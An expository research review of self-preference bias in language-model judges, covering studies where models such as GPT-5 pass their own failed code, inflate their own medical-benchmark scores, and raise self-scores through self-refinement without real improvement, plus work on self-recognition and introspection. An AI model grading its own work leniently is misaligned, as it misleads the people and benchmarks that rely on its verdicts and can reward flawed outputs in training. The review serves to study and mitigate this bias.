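On code, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5 marked 128 of its own 337 failed tests as passed. Its ratio was high largely because it was very accurate on the other models' code. Claude Haiku 4.5 was just as lenient with itself, but its ratio was far lower because it also passed many of the other models' failures. The judges look more alike in percentage points, with a difference of 36 for GPT-5, 20 for Llama 4 Maverick and 16 for Haiku.

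On the medical criteria, GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, while the two Llama judges were stricter with their own failures than with other models' (0.71 for Maverick and 0.80 for the smaller Scout). GPT-OSS-120B's ratio of 1.0 is probably too low, because it was one of the five models whose votes determined the reference. When Pombal and colleagues left its family out of the vote, its ratio rose to 1.26 and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

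The IFEval results are inconclusive. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, passed 96% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 however much it favoured itself. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on seven false passes, with a confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53.

### Are strong models' mistakes just harder to spot?

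GPT-5 might pass its own bad code simply because its bugs are subtle. Pombal and colleagues found that better models' mistakes are harder to judge. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs that the twelve judges graded with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's.

They then recalculated the ratios within groups of programs that were about equally hard to grade. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed high, at 13.7 and 14.7 in two of the harder groups and 7.4 in an easier one. Where the judges were at least 80% accurate, which covers about a fifth of GPT-5's failures, GPT-5 passed none of its own failed programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.8 in the four main groups. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio dropped from 6.0 to 1.1 in one of the hardest groups, so subtle bugs may explain much of its apparent self-preference.

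Another check used only the tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as Claude Sonnet 4.5's (209 tests), and 12.3 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as Qwen3 235B's (247 tests). Both intervals are wide (3.1 to 12.8 for Sonnet) but well above 1. On HealthBench, the same check gave ratios of about 1.45 for both models.

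These checks make a simple difference in difficulty an unlikely explanation for GPT-5's result. They don't show that GPT-5 favours its own writing, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread the problem when it wrote the code, it may misread it in the same way when it grades, and its own wrong output will then match the output it predicts while Sonnet's will not. GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts also suggest that something besides authorship affects the grades, since it marked as passes about 30% of the tests that GPT-5's code failed and only 20% of those its own code failed.

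### Medicine, complaints, summaries and captions

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues covers the newest models. On average, its eight judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other judges ranked them. All eight showed the effect, which was smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32 places. The average was about the same (1.26) when the judges had no list of criteria, and the effect did not differ clearly between medical specialties. In 200 simulated patient consultations, the effect was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

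Ansari and colleagues also repeated the ranking on 200 questions with each answer labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. The preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, whereas the names should have increased it if judges favoured themselves out of something like loyalty. Knowing the author is therefore not necessary for the preference, at least in this setting. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of labels, because a product name can only help a judge recognise its own answers if the judge knows which product it is. In the story-ingredient experiment of Chae and colleagues, the labels that raised scores used the words "your own selection" instead.

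Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, found a smaller effect in conversations between customer service agents and simulated customers with complaints. Four of the seven models that played the agent also served as judges. The researchers put the judges' scores on a common scale, then compared each judge's score for a conversation with the average of the other three. Every judge favoured its own conversations most, by 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B and 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5 scored GPT-4o mini 0.12 lower than the other judges did, so its preference did not extend to all of its developer's models.

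Zarei and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign of self-preference in news summaries, all of which had to be about a tenth as long as the article. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that both wrote and judged, gave its own summaries a win rate within 1.5 percentage points of the rate the other three judges gave them, and its rate was lower in three of four conditions. For other combinations of judge and writer, the differences reached 15 points. For example, GPT-4o-mini rated Qwen3-235B's summaries far above the consensus, and GPT-OSS-120B rated them far below it. Because only one model judged its own summaries, the study could not have detected a small bias, and Zarei and colleagues present the finding as a null result for their setting only.

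In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that process both images and text caption 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. They adjusted first for each judge's strictness and then for each writer's quality. All 12 models scored their own captions higher than the average judge did, whether or not the judge also saw captions written by people. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption, which described a beekeeper who was not in the picture.

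The caption scores measure how unusual a judge's rating of its own captions is, but not how many points it adds. The last step of the calculation divides by the spread of the judges' scores for the same writer, so a tiny difference can produce a high value if the other judges' scores are close together. The highest score, 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, is close to the maximum possible with 12 judges, about 3.3. The study is more informative about model families, finding that LLaVA-1.5, an open model, favoured two later LLaVA models built with some of its components or training data.

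### Why the results differ

The results can differ greatly even for a single model. GPT-OSS-120B had a ratio of 6.0 on code, about 1.0 to 1.3 on medical criteria, and no measurable preference on summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its own failed code 1.8 times as often as failed code from unrelated models, but when Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on equally good answers, it had the strongest preference for other models' answers. Eight of the 20 favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed almost no preference.

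Part of the difference comes from the task. To grade code, a judge has to work out the right answer, and the programs it wrongly passes are likely to be those where it got the problem wrong itself. A judge comparing two competent summaries of the same article has fewer chances to make this kind of mistake. Zarei and colleagues also limited the summaries' length, which removed a feature that judges tend to reward. The task also mattered in Roytburg and colleagues' tests, where much more self-preference remained on MMLU than on MATH500.

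Self-preference also depends on the format of the judgement. Pombal and colleagues compared four formats on IFEval, using only open models. Self-preference was much more severe when the judge chose between two answers than when it graded one answer, with or without separate criteria. They suggest that a direct comparison makes it easier for a judge to identify its own answer, and judges did have higher self-preference ratios on outputs they recognised as theirs. A simpler explanation is that a slight preference is enough to decide a close comparison but may not turn a fail into a pass.

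Finally, the ratio counts only failures that the judge passed, while the total score also depends on good work that it failed, so one can show self-preference when the other doesn't. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Scout passed its own failures less often than other models' failures, yet the total score it gave itself was 2.6 points too high after adjusting for its general leniency. The ratio can also rise when a judge becomes more accurate. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, while its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

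### Effects on benchmark scores

Pombal and colleagues calculated how far each judge's verdicts would shift the models' HealthBench scores (maximum 100) relative to the panel. They subtracted each judge's average shift to correct for leniency. The largest shift in a judge's own favour was 10.9 points, for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points. The models in second and fourth place were 4.4 points apart, so a shift as large as GPT-5's could change a ranking.

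Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points, which is the source of the study's headline figure of "up to 10 points", but not all of that shift is self-preference. Gemma 3 4B also marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points, and the two shifts together would erase the gap between the weakest Gemma model and the best model in the study. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will push all scores towards the middle. Six other judges, including the Llama models and the smaller Qwen models, also raised Gemma 3 4B's score by 3 to 5 points. This suggests that perhaps 6 to 8 of the 10.9 points are specific to Gemma 3 4B judging itself. The rise in GPT-5's score when it judged itself is harder to explain this way, because no other judge raised GPT-5's score by more than 1.9 points.

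Judges were more likely to overlook their own failures on criteria that describe something a good answer should avoid, and on conversations about communication or emergency referrals. The estimate for communication was the largest but very uncertain.

A real bias may still leave a ranking almost unchanged. In the complaint study, all four judges, including DeepSeek, put GPT-5 first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro second. Their rankings of the seven agents differed only in that DeepSeek placed Gemini 2.5 Flash above Llama 3.3 70B. The differences in quality between agents were much larger than the judges' self-preference.

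The medical rankings are easier to distort because the models in the middle are close together. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference of 2.94 places implies that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other seven judges ranked them at about 4.7. A benchmark with Sol as its only judge would rank it near the top. OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarking, according to a review cited by Ansari and colleagues. In their own study, the two OpenAI models had the largest self-preferences.

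### Refining and training on one's own verdicts

When a model revises its work according to its own scores, the scores can rise without the work improving. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Pride and Prejudice* with six models, including GPT-4. In the main experiment, the models translated sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. For ten rounds, each model then criticised its translation, revised it, and kept the revision only if it gave the new version a higher score.

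A graduate student scored 50 of the Yoruba translations for each of three models, before and after the revisions, on a scale from −25 to 0. The translations had not measurably improved, but the models' scores had risen:

| Model | Own score minus human score, first draft | Own score minus human score, after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

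In one case, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic as one about four rats that had developed diabetes. Each revision polished the wording without correcting the meaning. After two revisions, GPT-4 gave its translation a perfect score, while the human score was still −11. Larger models and accurate external feedback reduced the problem.

Xu and colleagues call this an amplification of self-bias, but the rule for keeping revisions would inflate even an unbiased judge's scores. If a first draft and ten revisions are equally good and their scores differ only through random error, the highest score will be too high by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. The models also did not score one another's translations, so the gap on the first drafts may reflect leniency towards any translation.

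Later work has found that self-refinement can still do harm, but has not confirmed that authorship is the reason. Ng and colleagues found that it consistently lowered the quality of complaint handling, often by turning a reasonable reply into one that stalled the conversation or lost sight of what the customer wanted. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested the role of authorship more directly in four models. It compared how often a model accepted a correction to its own draft with how often a fresh model accepted it, using only corrections that a program had confirmed to be right. It found little or no sign that models were less likely to accept corrections to their own drafts. However, accepting a correct fix is easier than finding the mistake.

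Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make models exploit flawed rewards sooner when they train on their own verdicts, but they did not test this. A uniform preference may matter less in training than on a leaderboard, because if every answer comes from the model itself, adding the same bonus to all of them doesn't change which answers score best. Uneven leniency is the danger, because if a model reliably misses one type of error in its own work, answers with that error will score too well and training will make them more common.

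### How much panels of judges help

A common remedy is to combine judges from several families, so that no model's score for its own text decides the result. Koyama and colleagues trained a weighted panel of five models to match human ratings of captions. Judging alone, the five models gave their own captions scores from 1.05 to 3.03 on the study's scale. The panel's scores for the same models' captions ranged from −0.90 to 0.67, and it agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did alone. The researchers picked this combination because its overall bias was closest to zero, so a panel chosen in advance would probably do worse.

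On code, Pombal and colleagues compared five judges' ratios with the ratios for the same models' code when all five judges voted and the majority decided:

| Model | Tests its code passed | Ratio when it judges alone | Ratio when the panel judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 1.78 | 1.29 |
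| GPT-5 | 94% | 20.15 | 4.18 |

The panel removed most of GPT-5's advantage, but GPT-5's failed code was still 4.18 times as likely to pass as failed code from unrelated models. Little of this remaining advantage may be self-preference. The panel's ratios rise almost in step with the quality of the models' code, as we would expect if they mainly reflect how subtle each model's bugs are. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

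Voting can't correct a mistake that most judges make. Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that every model's code failed, where the right verdict is always "fail" and any agreement beyond chance must come from shared errors. That agreement was 0.15 for code and 0.31 for IFEval, out of a maximum of 1. They also found that dropping criteria on which judges often disagree reduces self-preference, though this can't catch errors the judges share.

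Panels that average their members' rankings have a further problem, because each model's ranking of itself still counts. In the medical study, Sol came fourth with an average rank of 4.30 and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifth with 4.39. Without each model's ranking of itself, the averages become about 4.67 and 4.47, and the two change places. Excluding these self-rankings is easy, but it leaves in the rankings from related models.

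It is less clear which judges make the best panel. Pombal and colleagues analyzed 2,497 possible panels and concluded that accurate members matter most and a mix of families matters somewhat. But their analysis predicts the members' average ratio when each judges alone, not the panel's ratio. They also found higher ratios in panels with more accurate members, so the analysis doesn't show that accuracy reduces the bias.

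## Can models recognise their own text, and does recognition cause the preference?

Some models can pick out their own text more often than chance, but their success depends heavily on the format of the question. Much of it may come from choosing whichever text looks best. Training a model to recognise its own text usually makes it prefer that text more. However, the training may change recognition and preference separately, which weakens the evidence that recognition causes the preference in ordinary judges.

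### The original argument

The claim that recognition causes self-preference comes from Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised 2,000 news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Summaries are one sentence long in XSUM and three or four short highlights in CNN/DailyMail, and both datasets include a human-written summary of each article. Each model then judged its own summary against one from another source, choosing the one it had written in one prompt and the one it preferred in a separate prompt. The score for each task is the average probability the judge gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no tendency either way.

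GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The other two models did only slightly better than chance, and Llama 2 could tell its summaries apart from human ones but not from those of the GPT models. GPT-4 also preferred its own summaries most strongly, with scores of 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail.

To check whether GPT-4's summaries deserved this, 20 annotators made 900 comparisons between the models' summaries. They preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 in 57% of comparisons, GPT-4 to Llama 2 in 63%, and GPT-3.5 to Llama 2 in 58%. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that the models' preferences were out of proportion to the differences in quality. But the annotators' win rates are only loosely comparable with the models' scores, which also cover comparisons with human summaries. Self-preference was greatest in those comparisons, and the annotators did not judge them. Also,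 if one model's summaries are always slightly better, annotators who disagree a lot will still produce win rates near 50%, while a consistent judge would pick that model almost every time. A better argument is that, for some pairs of models, the two self-preference scores add up to more than 1, so on at least some articles each model must have preferred its own summary, and they can't both have been right.

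Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify which of two summaries they had written. They report that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after 500 examples. The detailed scores for GPT-3.5 fit this, at 0.896 on XSUM and 0.959 on CNN/DailyMail when trained on the same dataset. Llama 2 scored only 0.454 and 0.592, which is hard to reconcile with 90% accuracy.

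Across all the models, trained and untrained, the relationship between recognition and preference was close to linear. The effect also carried over between datasets. After GPT-3.5 was trained to recognise its own XSUM summaries, its preference for its own CNN/DailyMail summaries rose from 0.431 to 0.75, although its training included no CNN/DailyMail examples and no questions about which summary was better.

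They also considered the reverse explanation, that models recognise their own summaries because those summaries are better. If so, fine-tuning might have improved recognition by improving the writing. But judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries, giving those of the fine-tuned models an average score of 0.46. This rules out better writing as the reason for better recognition. A judge may still use its own opinion of quality to guess who wrote a text.

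### What fine-tuning may have changed

Fine-tuning made the models more confident, and that alone can change both the recognition and preference scores. Suppose a judge gives its own summary a probability of 0.6 in 60% of pairs, and gives the other summary a probability of 0.6 in the remaining 40%. Its average score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it makes the same choices with a probability of 1, the score rises to 0.60. If this happens on both questions, both scores rise even though the judge's choices stay the same.

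Panickssery and colleagues tried to rule out side effects of training by fine-tuning models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. They found that these control models fell on the same line as the other models and took this as support for their hypothesis. The scores below are for GPT-3.5, trained and tested on CNN/DailyMail.

| What GPT-3.5 learned to do | Recognition score | Preference score |
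|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Pick its own summary (500 examples) | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.500 | 0.500 |

I think these results weaken the causal claim. Learning only to compare lengths should not have made a model much worse at recognising its own text, yet its recognition score fell to 0.169 and its preference score fell too. The most likely explanation is that it kept picking the longer summary whatever the question was. The prompts for all these tasks had the same system message and nearly the same layout, and differed mainly in the final question. If GPT-3.5's own highlights were usually the shorter ones, the model would reject them on both the recognition and preference questions. The model that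 always answers "1" is the clearest example of the problem, because it falls exactly on the line without recognising anything.

A model trained to pick its own summary could have formed the same sort of habit. When asked which summary is better, it would then choose its own without first identifying it as its own.

Panickssery and colleagues also compared models' recognition and preference answers on individual pairs of summaries, using a rank correlation in which 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Before any fine-tuning, the correlation for GPT-3.5 was about 0.4 on both datasets. For Llama 2 it was 0.73 on XSUM and 0.50 on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2 was the worst at recognising itself, yet its two answers were the most closely linked. Successful recognition can't explain that link, but a cue that affects both answers could. Panickssery and colleagues say their controls support a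 causal claim only about a model's general ability, not about individual examples.

It is also doubtful that the two GPT models favoured their own summaries to begin with. Roytburg and colleagues found that both models voted for their own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior ones.

### Training a model to claim someone else's text

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models to recognise their own text, then used them as judges on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions. Each judge ranked its own answers among those of other models. After training on pairs of chatbot replies, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions.

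They then trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify Qwen's text as its own. As a judge, it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places. Qwen, trained to identify text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B as its own, moved that model's answers up by 0.33 places. The preference therefore follows whichever text the model has learned to identify as its own, regardless of who wrote it.

This is better evidence than the summary experiments, because ranking many answers is unlike the training task of choosing between two. But a habit of selecting Qwen-like text could still carry over to the ranking, and the effect was strongest when the training format most resembled judging. A useful control, which neither study included, would be to train GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text *as Qwen's*. The model would learn the same differences in style without learning to claim the text as its own. If Qwen's answers still rose in its rankings,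 the claim of authorship would explain little of the effect.

### Swapping the names

The label-swapping experiment mentioned earlier tested the causal claim without any training. The scores measure how strongly each judge preferred its own summary when the names printed after the summaries were missing, correct or swapped.

| Judge | XSUM: no names | XSUM: correct | XSUM: swapped | CNN: no names | CNN: correct | CNN: swapped |
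|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

GPT-4's scores on XSUM fit the recognition hypothesis well. Adding the correct name barely raised its preference for its own summary, as we would expect if GPT-4 could already recognise that summary, and adding the wrong name reversed the preference. On CNN/DailyMail, where its self-preference was strongest, the wrong name had little effect. Either the label didn't change which summary GPT-4 identified as its own, or most of its preference there had another source.

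Llama 2's scores rose sharply with either set of names, so the particular names can't explain the rise. Even with GPT-4, a name may raise a summary's score by suggesting a strong model, as well as by identifying the author. Chae and colleagues later avoided this problem with labels such as "your own selection", which also raised scores. Labels can show that a belief about authorship affects the verdict, but not that judges form such a belief without being told who wrote the text.

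### Choosing the best text

If a judge answers "which of these did you write?" by choosing the better text, a strong model will seem to recognise itself and a weak one will do worse than chance. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*. Borrowing the idea of a bank's security questions, they had ten models each write questions whose answers should reveal whether the same model had replied. One question asked the model to choose any entity and describe three of its unique attributes. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

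Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model with no information about authorship should score 50%, so GPT-3.5 was using some information, but it led to the wrong author. The models largely agreed on whose answers to claim as their own, and the resulting order resembled a public ranking of model ability, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The pattern was much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred.

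Obvious giveaways explain some of the successes. Llama 3 70B often began by complimenting the user, and Opus often began by saying that an AI couldn't really do what the question asked. Opus recognised its own answers 82% of the time when they had a preamble and 62% when they had neither a preamble nor a refusal. For Llama 3 70B, accuracy was 88% with refusals and 67% without either. Both models stayed above chance on the plain answers, so these giveaways were not the only cue.

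St. Amand and colleagues measured how quality affects self-recognition in 21 models, using summaries, chat replies, answers to safety questions, and code. For quality, they used Elo ratings from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which come from human votes. When the models had to pick their own text from two, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points a model was rated above its rival. A typical model would be right about 60% of the time against an equally rated rival, 75% against one rated 100 points lower, and 45% against one rated 100 points higher. Recognition and preference were also closely related, with one accounting for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the type of text.

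The 60% figure suggests that models don't identify their own answers by quality alone. Of the 23 model configurations with ratings, 17 were reliably above chance against equally rated rivals. But ratings reflect the average voter's taste, and a model that writes to its own taste may still prefer its own answer to an equally rated one and claim it for that reason. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for length or correctness.

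This makes correlations between recognition and self-preference hard to interpret. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between them across more than 6,600 cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse one. Pombal and colleagues found that when nine open judges recognised code as their own, they were 1.88 times as likely to pass failures in it as in unrelated models' code. But if a judge wrongly assesses its own faulty program as correct, that error may lead it both to pass the program and to identify it as its own.

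### An internal signal for "I wrote this"

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by looking inside a model. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, first tested what the small Llama 3 8B could recognise. It seemed able to tell its own text from that of people and other models, but its texts were often longer. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from people's, but it lost most of its ability to tell its writing from that of other chat models. Telling chat models apart matters more for a judge that compares them.

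When shown one text at a time, the chat model correctly judged whether it had written the text 57%, 61% and 66% of the time on three datasets, and did no better than chance on a fourth. The base model, the version before chat training, was at chance on all four. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned what its own output looks like during chat training. They also found that its answers correlated only weakly with perplexity, at 0.16 at most. Yet on one dataset its own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, so choosing the more predictable text would almost always have been right.

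They then looked for a direction in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly and subtracted its average activations for the human texts from those for its own. Adding this vector at about the middle layer made the model claim nearly any text as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny nearly any text. Removing the direction reduced how often the model claimed authorship from about 50% to under 30%. The model also claimed a text when they applied the vector only to the words of that text and not to the answer. Adding the vector at the same layer had no effect on an unrelated yes/no task, so it did not just push the model towards answering "yes".

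This is good evidence that the model has an internal signal it uses to answer questions about authorship, but it is less certain what the signal represents. Cheerful, conversational texts activated it most, and unpleasant or highly technical texts activated it least. The signal may therefore respond to chatbot-like text in general, including text by other chatbots. The experiments also measured claims of authorship, not grades, so they don't show that the signal makes a judge give higher grades.

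G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, reached a similar view of a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own one-sentence summaries, and close to zero for human summaries and for famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence. The famous passages are highly predictable to the model, so predictability alone doesn't explain the high probabilities for its own summaries. It gave about the same probability for summaries written by the base model as for its own. G. suggests that the model recognises text it could have produced.

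G. then told the model to play 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, and to write summaries as each of them. In its ordinary role as the Assistant, the character that chat training gives it, the model claimed 89% of the librarian's text as its own and 5% of the pirate's. It claimed less of a character's text the harder that text was for the Assistant to predict, relative to the character who wrote it. When the model judged text while playing a character, the result for a pair of characters often depended on which one it was playing. As the pirate, it claimed the dragon's text with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon, it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

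For the most distinctive characters, the best predictor of whether a character claimed to have written a text was how much more easily it could predict the text than the Assistant could. How easily the real author could predict the text mattered much less. G. proposes that the model compares two hypotheses, "this character wrote it" and "the Assistant wrote it", but the evidence for this is correlational.

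Context also affects whether a model identifies text as its own. When G. altered activations related to uncertainty on the words *before* a human-written summary, the probability the model assigned to having written the summary rose from 0.16 to 0.71. The same change on the words of the summary itself never made the model identify human text as its own.

### How the question can hide or create the ability

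*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the most discouraging results. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, each wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, then had to name the author of each text from a list of all ten. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four models ever named themselves.

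GPT-4.1 named itself every time. If Bai and colleagues had shown it only its own writing, it would have seemed to have perfect recognition.

Naming the author of a text also requires knowledge of the model's own name and of how other models write, which has little to do with recognising its own style. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" couldn't be a real model because OpenAI hadn't released it yet. GLM 4.5, a Chinese model, said it was Claude in half of its answers to "Who are you?". GPT-5 once attributed a text to Claude because it contained the phrase "not merely", but the text was by Gemini, which used that phrase the most.

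A yes/no question avoids the problem of names, but a model may say no because it is reluctant to claim authorship, even if it can recognise its own text. When Bai and colleagues asked each model whether it had written a text, most of them usually said no. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Panickssery and colleagues had seen the same reluctance in GPT-4, which gave its own summaries an average probability of only 0.039 of being its own. Llama 2 gave summaries from every source a probability of about 0.72.

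The scoring can also hide the ability. Only one text in ten was the model's own, so a model that always answered no would be right 90% of the time, and Bai and colleagues used this as their baseline. The average accuracy was 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones. But if a model answers yes for 60% of its own texts and 20% of the others, its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 78%, below the baseline, even though it is three times as likely to answer yes for its own texts. Giving equal weight to its own and other texts gives a fairer score of 70%, where always answering yes or always answering no would get 50%. Low accuracy in this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise its own text, though the near-random naming results are harder to explain this way.

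St. Amand and colleagues used equal weighting for single texts and told the models that half of the texts were their own. They also varied whether the text appeared as a quotation in the user's message or as the model's own earlier turn. The table shows the estimated accuracy against an equally rated rival.

| Model | Two texts, quoted | One text, quoted | Two texts, as own turns | One text, as own turns |
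|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% | 79% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 53% | 69% | 52% |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% | 72% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% | 52% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% | 51% | 51% |

Of these models, Qwen is the best at recognising its own text when shown two quoted texts, but it is close to chance when shown one. GPT-4.1, which claimed every text as its own in the naming test, does better with one quoted text than with two. St. Amand and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between earlier studies comes from their different formats. Because recognition depends on format, a judge grading one answer against a rubric may be much less likely to recognise its own work than a judge comparing two answers.

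*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) also avoids the problem, by not asking the model a question. It changes part of a model's answer and checks whether the model remarks on the change, because models tend to say yes when asked if they noticed tampering. This bias is the opposite of GPT-5's reluctance to claim authorship, so neither a "yes" nor a "no" can safely be taken as true.

### Checking a reply against an earlier state

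Within a single conversation, a model may have better evidence than style that a text is its own. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then replaced the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said the word was an accident.

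The models could have worked this out by rereading the sentence and considering what they would have said, or by using activations from before the reply, which already contain a prediction of what comes next. To find out which they did, Lindsey added a vector representing "bread" to the activations on the original sentence, as if the model had been about to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 then became less likely to call the word an accident, and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. A vector for another word did not have this effect, and neither did the "bread" vector when added after the reply. A general push towards talking about bread should have worked in either place, so the model seems to compare the reply with what it was previously prepared to say.

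The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable and that the set-up is artificial. Researchers also disagree about a related experiment, in which models report whether they notice a concept that researchers have injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated it with Qwen and Llama models and found that they often detect the injection but name the wrong concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether such models represent their own states or only react to an irregularity and then report it. Similarly, in the "bread" result, the model may only be registering that a word doesn't match its earlier prediction.

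A judge normally can't make this check. A model's activations at any point depend on all the text up to that point. When it writes an answer, its activations reflect the user's request, any system instructions and often a long chain of private reasoning. When the same model later judges the answer in a new conversation, it processes the words after a different prompt, usually as a quotation next to a competing answer. It no longer has the prediction it made just before writing, so it can use only the words themselves and any clues they contain about who wrote them.

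Presenting the text as the model's own earlier turn, after the original request, should bring back part of that state. St. Amand and colleagues found that this helped Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 recognise their own text when comparing two texts, but it didn't help most of the other models, and it didn't help with single texts. A model can respond differently internally to its own text even when it is poor at identifying what it wrote. G. and Lindsey, for example, found that each of five chat models was less uncertain about the next token when processing its own text than when processing text from any of the other four.

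## Why is a model's own text familiar to it, and why would a judge favour familiar text?

Models usually find their own text easier to predict than other models' text, although probability theory doesn't guarantee this. There is also evidence that some judges favour predictable text more than humans do. The reason is less clear. Predictability may influence the judge's verdict directly, training may link a text's probability to its reward, or the same beliefs and tastes may shape both what a model writes and what it approves.

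### What probability theory guarantees

Suppose one model writes by drawing tokens from a distribution q, and another model reads the result and predicts the tokens with a distribution p. The reader's average surprise is the *cross-entropy*:

H(q, p) = −Σ q log p.

If the writer reads its own text, its average surprise is just its entropy, H(q) = −Σ q log q. The difference between the two is

H(q, p) − H(q) = Σ q log(q/p).

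This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. Since log z ≤ z − 1 for any positive z, Σ q log(p/q) ≤ Σ q (p/q − 1) = Σp − Σq = 0, and reversing the sign gives the result. So no model can have a lower average surprise on text drawn from q than q itself.

This compares different readers of the same text. A judge is a single reader comparing its own text with someone else's, and here there is no guarantee. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, with p = (0.6, 0.4) and q = (0.9, 0.1). The average surprises, in natural logarithms, are:

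| | Read by p | Read by q |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by p | 0.673 | 0.984 |
| Text written by q | 0.551 | 0.325 |

In each row, the model that wrote the text predicts it best. But p predicts q's text better (0.551) than its own (0.673), because q nearly always writes the first token, which is also the more likely token under p. When p writes, it produces the less likely token 40% of the time.

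However, two models can't both find the other's text easier than their own. Adding up how much harder each finds the other's text gives

[H(q, p) − H(p)] + [H(p, q) − H(q)] = Σ q log(q/p) + Σ p log(p/q) ≥ 0.

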